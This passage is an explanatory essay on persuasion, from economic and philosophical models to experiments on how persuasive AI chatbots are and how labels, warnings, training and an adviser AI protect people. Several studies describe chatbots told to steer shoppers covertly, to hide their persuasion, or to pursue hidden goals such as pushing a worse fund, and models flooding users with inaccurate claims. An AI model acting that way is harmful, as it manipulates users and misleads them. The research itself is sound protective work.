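*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) shows how persuasion can leave a listener worse off than if she had heard nothing. In the paper, the persuader offers a "model", meaning an interpretation of facts the listener already has, but no new evidence. She adopts whichever interpretation makes those facts least surprising.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. In truth, each startup had the same chance of success. The investor starts by regarding every value of that chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Bayes's rule then gives the next startup's chance of success as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. Three successes in five attempts give 4/7, or 57 per cent.

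The persuader says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. Three successes in three attempts give an estimated 80 per cent chance that the next startup will succeed. His story is false, but it fits the record better than the truth does. The probability of this exact sequence of results was 1.7 per cent if nothing changed, and 8.3 per cent if the entrepreneur made a fresh start after two failures. An investor who compares the two stories by how well they fit will choose the false one, and may put money into a company she would have been right to avoid.

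In an appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into an information component and a framing component. The information component is what the listener would gain by replacing her own interpretation with the true one, and on average it never hurts her. The framing component is what she loses by using the persuader's interpretation instead of the true one. The investor's own interpretation was already correct, so listening could only hurt her.

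More facts would not necessarily protect her. When Schwartzstein and Sunderam simulated a persuader who could tell listeners to count only the most recent of a series of coin flips, a longer record helped him because it gave him more lucky streaks to choose from. Also hearing the true interpretation did little to help listeners when the coin was close to fair. A rival who argued the other way pushed listeners' beliefs back towards where they had started, so they learned less from the flips than they should have. In the published version, Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader with several listeners does better if he can send each a private, tailored message, as a chatbot can.

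Such a persuader is limited because a story that fits the facts very well makes them look unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. For example, nobody could use a single successful free throw to convince a basketball fan that the player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time.

In *Tailored Stories*, Aina considers a persuader who offers several interpretations before knowing what the listener will observe. If the listener adopts whichever interpretation best fits what she then sees, her confidence in his conclusion can rise no matter what she sees. This cannot happen to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, whose confidence must fall after some observations if it rises after others.

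Schwartzstein and Sunderam's results depend on a fairly trusting listener. She doesn't come up with her own interpretations, and she doesn't discount a story because the person telling it has an interest in it or made it up after seeing the facts. Many people are warier than that with a salesman. But she doesn't have to be stupid. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare her to a comedy audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but could not have written it. Wojtowicz argues in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) that the computation required is a main reason persuasive messages are hard to produce. If so, an AI system that can try thousands of interpretations in the time a person takes to think of one has a large advantage, even when both have the same facts.

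### Arguments one cannot refute

Philosophers have reached similar conclusions by asking what a person should do about a good argument against something she knows. Saul Kripke raised the problem now called the dogmatism paradox. If a woman knows that her bank is sound, then any evidence that it is not sound must be misleading. She doesn't want misleading evidence to influence her, so it seems that she should ignore all evidence against anything she knows. Gilbert Harman replied in print in 1973 that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once she has read a convincing report of the bank's losses, she may no longer know that it is sound, and then she can't dismiss the report as misleading.

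Harman's reply works less well against someone who decides beforehand not to read such reports, since at that point she still has her knowledge. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl accepts that a person should sometimes do what the dogmatist recommends. For Fantl, being open-minded towards an argument includes being willing to be significantly persuaded if, after spending time on it, one finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Fantl thinks people should often be unwilling. Zeno argued that nothing moves, and someone who can't say where he went wrong still knows that things move. Fantl extends this point to disputed subjects such as vaccination and global warming. Fantl even holds that a lack of expertise can help, because a layperson can reason that a technical argument would look convincing to her whether or not it was sound, and that an expert could probably find the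 mistake.

This view is weak as practical advice because people who are wrong also think they know. A man who is certain that vaccines cause autism could follow Fantl's rule as conscientiously as a doctor who is certain they don't. Fantl grants that the book offers little help in working out whether one knows something.

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason for refusing to listen that holds even if the refuser is wrong. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic catastrophes, and finding him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. They could not all be right, so he concluded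 that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to trust the professors.

In effect Alexander had measured his own error rate. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he says, then an argument's being convincing is no evidence at all, and one should keep one's earlier belief. In the example of the 100 claims, equal success with truths and falsehoods would leave the chance at 30 per cent. He applies this policy mainly to fields he knows little about and which are notorious for deceptive arguments, and otherwise trusts his own reason. But he thinks a less educated person, whom any politician or swindler could out-argue, is right to apply it far more widely and refuse to believe anything that sounds weird.

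Alexander could at least rely on professors to be mostly right about ancient history. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), Ari Deller considers what would happen if highly persuasive arguments from unreliable sources were everywhere. Deller expects AI to become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and thinks problems in training may well leave it not reliably truthful. Deller argues that such AI would cause what philosophers call undercutting defeat, on a large scale, for beliefs that people have formed through argument. Undercutting defeat removes a person's grounds for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it has lost her reason to think the wall is red, though it may still be red.

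Refusing to talk to chatbots would be only a partial defence against this, because a friend might repeat a chatbot's argument. Deller's conclusion also depends on the systems being both very persuasive and unreliable about the truth. If they were much better at arguing for truths than for falsehoods, a convincing argument would still be good evidence.

### The errors a refuser keeps

The woman who rejected all 100 claims was right about the 70 false ones but wrong about the 30 true ones, and nothing the persuader could say would have corrected her. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, warns that people who learn to avoid persuasion may become locked into their existing ideology. Alexander also accepts that refusing to listen has a cost like this, because he thinks only people who still take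 strange arguments seriously can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

How much a person loses by refusing to listen depends on how accurate her beliefs already are. If 60 of the 100 claims were true but she thought only 30 were, she would still reject them all and be right only 40 times. If she had listened to the 90-and-80 persuader and acted on being convinced, she would have been right 62 times. He would be no better at telling truth from falsehood than before, and would help her only because he pushed her towards accepting claims that happened to be mostly true. People with badly mistaken beliefs therefore have the most to lose by refusing to listen, and they are usually in a poor position to know it.

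She can limit the damage by refusing selectively. She can turn away a chatbot that argues for a fixed conclusion and still read official statistics, or ask someone who has been right before and has nothing to gain.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the computer scientist Wei Dai debated a much larger version of the same danger online in 2021. Christiano wanted to protect deliberation, in which people work out what they really believe and want, from competition, which favours whatever ideas spread fastest or help their holders win. He hoped that AI systems could eventually compete on people's behalf, by earning money and keeping them safe, while people took their time to think. He expected persuasion to complicate this plan, because people deliberate by talking to one another, which also gives them chances to manipulate one another.

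Dai doubted that people would think well if nothing forced them to. He suggested that habits of reasoning from the European Enlightenment had spread largely through conquest and the need to keep up with rivals, and might decay without that pressure. He also feared that people would fall for bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock them in. He guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed that failures the wisest people alive today could avoid would reduce it by 10 per cent, and harder ones by another 10 per cent.

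These numbers are hunches. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline. He pointed instead to people close to him who had become sure that the 2020 American election was stolen, and whose minds he could not change. Christiano thought it more likely that people would eventually recover from bad ideas, but he agreed that competition is currently an important check on deliberation and found removing it scary.

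Christiano attributed much of the first 10 per cent in his estimate to the possibility that people would lock in a bad view. He leaned towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, and admitted that this would be paternalistic. A person who refuses to listen commits herself to very little if she can withdraw the refusal next week, but to much more if she tells her own AI to filter out a subject permanently and to ignore any later change of mind.

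## Experiments on how persuasive AI is

Whether it is worth refusing to listen to a persuader depends partly on how often the persuader succeeds. In the most demanding test of AI persuasion so far, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four experiments, meaning they put their plans on record before collecting data.

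### AI against debaters and canvassers

The first three experiments concerned British policy proposals. Each participant talked with a randomly assigned partner, which was a human persuader, an AI persuader or a neutral control chatbot. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Participants could stop after two turns and had to stop after ten. The typical conversation with a persuader lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

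The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round knockout tournament among 1,154 people to find talented amateurs, and 87 of the best went on to compete with the AI systems. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies by vote, had three weeks' notice and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

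| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
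| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours of research and 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters did as well, and the best of them, a coached debater, moved it by an estimated 9.9 points. Just over half of the participants who began by opposing the policy still did not support it after talking to an AI. The other 48 per cent did, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

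The coaching tool let debaters read the instructions given to the AI that had beaten them and practise against it. It also showed them how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

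### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems match the debaters' pace and length. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day to keep the running average close to the debaters'. The slowed AI had no lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. Its conversations had as many turns as the full-speed AI's, so extra turns do not explain the full-speed AI's lead.

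The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limit. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference between how persuasive humans and AI were.

The limit cut speed, words and claims all at once, so this does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. But participants' ratings of their partners also suggest that they did. Under the limit, ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points.

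Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without judging the claims in it. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, the first two would be rational persuasion if the claims were true and relevant, while the third is closer to manipulation because it relies on a mental shortcut. A regulator watching such a conversation could not easily tell which was happening.

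The speed limit also complicates any right that applies only to highly persuasive AI. The same models beat experts at full speed but only matched them when slowed down, so a law would have to define "highly persuasive" by how a company runs a model as well as by which model it is. A company could escape such a law by making its chatbot respond more slowly and briefly.

### Inaccurate claims that people did not notice

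Participants barely noticed when claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as closely linked to changes of opinion.

Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and in that time the listener has to read the claim and type her replies. She can hardly inspect the claims as rational persuasion requires. Like the listener who faced the 90-and-80 persuader, she can learn little about what is true from being convinced. The comparison is loose, because a mostly sound case can contain some wrong figures, and some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

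### From parity to a clear lead

A year or so earlier, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and human persuaders of 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to distinguish from zero. But the results varied much more between studies than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular use of AI well.

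The meta-analysis covered work available by May 2025, and much of it tested AI under conditions that now look unfavourable to it. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message with no conversation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), one of the conversational studies, instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate. If AI's advantage comes from the amount it can write, that instruction removed most of it. Another study in the meta-analysis, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with members of the public who could earn money by influencing quiz-takers' answers, and found Claude more persuasive.

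Two larger projects appeared in *Science* and *Nature* at the end of 2025. The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The aim was to learn what makes one AI more persuasive than another, so the experiment did not use human persuaders. One factor was conversation, which moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model.

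The size of the model mattered less than many people had feared. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently by OpenAI in the later stages, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A duty that bound only the largest developers would therefore miss some persuasive models.

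The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since the largest Llama model made more false claims when told to make information up but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes a great many factual claims runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining everything that worked would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be wrong.

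*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. These chatbots also relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence, and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The team also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, where party loyalties were weaker. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. A commentary in *Science* on both projects, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, called AI effective but "not extraordinarily" persuasive.

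That judgement was fair for papers that had not compared AI with skilled humans. But AI may have been more persuasive than experts before an experiment showed it. In the *Science* project, the newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than the debaters did in the later experiment, though the issues and participants were different.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that newer chatbots persuaded more people than a real campaign advertisement did. An earlier study with an older model had found no clear difference. In August 2025, conversations with four models raised the share of Americans who favoured cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. The advertisement lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven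 turns, so part of the gap may reflect how long people spent on the subject.

Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to argue with information doesn't always make it more persuasive. The instruction made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. The number of claims AI systems make may explain why they are more persuasive than people, but asking a model for more claims can make it less persuasive.

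### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people donated to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper, reported by Clark in *Import AI 462*, put the AI's lead at 10.8 pence instead of 14.7. People who talked to the AI were more likely to donate, and those who donated gave more.

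Two other experiments used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults, who could then sign a petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

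The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it. Information raised signing by 16.2 points, while an AI that could mix all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Techniques that got more signatures than information did included helping people plan when and how they would act, and asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

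Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Suppose the woman with the budget already likes the idea of a basic income. A chatbot might leave her opinion unchanged and still get her to sign a petition and hand over her email address. A right to decline that covered only attempts to change her views would not help her.

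These results also limit what we can conclude from the debate experiments. If the techniques that change people's opinions differ from those that change their actions, a rule that slowed chatbots down or made them give fewer claims might do little to reduce their influence on what people do.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants to answer the same questions again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 did so, typically after ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

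The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main results. But it is consistent with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

By the year after a single conversation, most people's views are therefore about where they were before it. This weakens the case for treating one unwanted argument as a serious injury to someone's thinking. The fading matters less when a person acts straight away, because a vote or a donation stands even after the opinion behind it has faded. The follow-up also doesn't show what happens to someone who has a persuasive conversation every week. The effects might build up, or she might grow tired of the subject.

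### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

If tailoring made AI much more persuasive, a right to refuse profiling would protect people from a lot of influence. The best-known evidence that tailoring has this effect came from Salvi and colleagues, who had 900 Americans debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

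When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people who did not have them. GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive opponent in about 64 per cent of the cases where there was a difference (odds of 1.81 to 1). Without the facts, GPT-4 did not clearly beat humans, and having them gave humans no detectable advantage.

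Testing whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing GPT-4 with the data directly to GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues originally found a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in an *Author Correction* and raised the p-value to 0.07. The confidence interval for the effect of personal data now runs from 3 per cent lower odds to 128 per cent higher, so the experiment is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

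Larger experiments have narrowed the range of estimates for how much tailoring adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of tailoring in their 2025 experiments, including giving the model a person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of about 9 points, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

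Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that texts GPT-4 had tailored to readers' profiles changed readers' views no more than neutral texts did. This is weaker evidence against tailoring than it seems, because the study didn't include untailored GPT-4 texts, which might also have failed to persuade.

Some studies do find that tailoring helps. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages matched to people's personality or values worked better than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short charity appeals by humans and by GPT-4.5, some tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailoring increased donations in one of their two experiments. In the other, the only clear finding about tailoring was that appeals did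 worse when they were tailored to a different kind of person from the reader.

On balance, basic facts about a person seem to make AI only a little more persuasive. One likely reason is that AI can already tailor its arguments to what the person says in conversation. When someone explains why she dislikes a policy, an AI with no profile of her can answer her actual objection, which is probably more useful than knowing her age. Turning off profiling would not prevent this. But the experiments gave the models much less information than some companies hold, so they do not show how persuasive a chatbot could be with years of someone's private messages or bank records.

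A longer experiment at Google DeepMind found that repeated use mattered more than personal data. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with a chatbot on five consecutive days about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them. After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take its advice than the third group. They may have found the personalisation presumptuous, but the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so the instructions to personalise could be the cause.

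Participants in all three groups then became more willing to take advice and felt closer to the chatbot. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether using one caused these changes or whether they came from something else, such as answering the same questions five days running. Personal data made no difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, though those whose chatbot had a memory revealed more about themselves as the days went by. A person might reasonably refuse profiling to protect her privacy, even if refusing did little to protect her from persuasion.

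### People who had already agreed to talk

The participants in the expert comparison had signed up for a study and earned about £12 an hour, and many came back for several sessions. They had in effect already chosen not to decline persuasion, so the 13-point effect shows how much AI can persuade people who make that choice.

People who would have refused might respond differently, though it is hard to guess in which direction. Some people avoid political argument because their minds are made up, and AI would probably persuade them less. Others avoid it because they know they are easily persuaded. AI could affect them more, and they also have the most to gain from a right to refuse.

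Participants were also paid for their attention. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* projects, points out that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but stayed for seven on average. This suggests some real interest, though they had already set the time aside. When Velez and colleagues slipped arguments into eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, the effect on opinion was small.

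The human persuaders also worked under artificial conditions. They and the participants were strangers who could only type, and the persuaders could not paste in prepared arguments. A canvasser might do better in person, and a doctor or an old friend has a standing that a stranger lacks. The experiments therefore do not show that a chatbot is more persuasive than the people whose advice its users already trust.

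Hackenburg and colleagues did not study what happens after someone says no. Participants who had heard enough could end the conversation, and the persuader could not talk them out of leaving or try again the next day. A company's chatbot may be able to do both, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well a refusal would hold up against a persuader that tried to overcome it.

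## Experiments on warnings, labels and other protections

A person who refuses to listen to a chatbot also misses anything true it would have told her. If a label or warning protected people well enough, they could keep talking to the chatbot, and nobody would need to stop it from arguing. For a label or warning to work, a person would have to notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade her, and then either resist its arguments or leave without losing what she came for. Most experiments on such protections are about whether people notice persuasion and whether they resist it.

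### Labels on sponsored books

Shops and search engines already label their adverts. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether labels also work in conversation. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. They made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

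Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models from different developers. For one group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the others, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| How the shop promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
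|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Participants in the labelled group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a label on each promoted product. More than half still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with a true drop of about 12 points or with none. The researchers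 ran the labelled condition a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

The detection score combines two questions. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. When the chatbot persuaded without labels or concealment, only 22.3 per cent of people noticed something, but 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored, so the average score was 17.9 per cent. When the chatbot hid its aim, only 14.6 per cent noticed anything.

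Labels helped people notice, roughly doubling the detection score, but 35.1 per cent still seems low for people who had read a warning. Some of them may have seen the labels and answered no because they didn't consider a labelled advert to be bias.

The labels may have done little to help people resist because they marked the sponsored book but did not alert people to how the chatbot described the other books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the others or described them flatly. In some labelled conversations, the chatbot also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

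When the chatbot had to tone down its tactics to hide the persuasion, its success rate for the imaginary sponsors fell by 20.5 points. Disclosing the persuasion reduced it much less. This suggests that a labelling law would do little to make a company's chatbot less persuasive, which is a reason to doubt that the law would protect customers much.

Participants could also swap their chosen book for $1, and about a third kept the book. When the researchers then explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in every persuasion group, including the labelled one. People evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. But the stakes were low, since few people care much which novel they get, and someone choosing a mortgage might take a label more seriously.

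### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Labelling a message as AI-written, without mentioning its aim, seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which messages labelled as AI-written or possibly biased could still sway people. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, researchers who had tested ChatGPT on strongly held beliefs report little evidence that its persuasiveness came from its identity as a source. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the conversations reduced belief in conspiracies whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI.

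Knowing that one is talking to an AI may even weaken resistance to persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's starting view, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to a chatbot. Those who thought their partner was an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

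Tomaino's explanation is that people like changing someone's mind but see little point in trying to change a machine's. Many participants thought an AI's position was fixed in its code. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so those who stopped arguing became easier to persuade. When the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. Tomaino also reports that the AI lost its advantage when participants could not reply to its message.

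This last result may explain why labels on written messages matter so little, since readers have no one to argue with. It does not explain why recognising the AI made no difference in the conspiracy conversations. Evidence from the earlier debates between Americans and GPT-4 is closer to Tomaino's result. According to the magazine Reason, participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's side than those who believed they were debating a person. But participants had guessed which they were debating, and something about the debate could have influenced both the guess and the change of mind.

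People who think a chatbot won't change its position are often right, as with the budget chatbot and its fixed instruction. But arguing with it could still protect them by making them recall the reasons for their own views.

### Warnings and training

Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them looks more promising than telling them that it is an AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a model that tried to shift their views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that language models make mistakes and may present only one side of an issue, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Their opinions moved 48 per cent less than those of people who did not read it (confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent), a difference of about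 2 points on a 100-point scale. The warning did not detectably reduce their trust in AI in general.

In the second of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for. This helped no more than the general warning alone, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Even a vague notice therefore seems to help more than Susser and colleagues' doubts about notices suggest, at least when the conversation is plainly about politics.

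A warning did much less in the bookshop experiment. Measuring the chatbot's effect as the increase over the 20 per cent of people who would have picked a sponsored book by chance, the warning and labels together removed only about a seventh of it. The experiments measured different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable. One plausible reason for the gap is that people often come to a political conversation with a view to defend, whereas a shopper with no favourite book does not.

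People also resist more when they think an AI favours the other political party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to talk participants out of the belief truthfully. Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the belief fell by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, 28 per cent less than the fall of 1.20 among people who had read nothing. In the group that read about the bias, 22 per cent abandoned the belief altogether, compared with 34 per cent of those who had read nothing.

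In the transcripts, people who had read the message wrote more and argued more with the AI instead of disengaging or dismissing it. This suggests how the message worked, and it fits Tomaino's account of resistance. But the AI was right by the standards of most economists, so the message made people more resistant to accurate information. A politician whose supporters were starting to check his claims with a chatbot could use the same message to make them resist accurate corrections.

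Training might help people be more selective. Fan and colleagues built a game in which people play the part of a language model in training. They guess the next word, imitate sample answers and choose between replies to earn a reward. In an experiment with 274 people, some played the game while others watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The players had 42 per cent lower odds of going along with the AI than the people who watched the video. The confidence interval runs from 1 to 66 per cent lower, so the benefit could be large or negligible.

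Among people who gave anything, players gave more to the charity than non-players did ($72 against $63) and less to the AI with no cause ($43 against $61). If that pattern held up in a larger experiment, it would be better news than a general fall in persuasion, because it would mean people had learned to tell good requests from bad ones.

### A second AI on the user's side

An adviser model is a second AI that watches a conversation and privately warns the user of possible manipulation. Unlike a warning given beforehand, it can point to specific things in the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested one with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help: which job candidate to hire, which investment fund to choose, which business strategy to present to a board, and which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four, picked at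 random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to a worse fund with a high broker's fee.

The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without an adviser and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The adviser ran on a weaker model and could not block or change anything the other AI wrote.

These percentages are based on few decisions. The 120 people faced two manipulative AIs each, which gave only about 30 decisions per situation with the adviser and 30 without. In three of the situations, the adviser cut the manipulator's success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points. The 19-point drop in the hiring decision could be due to chance.

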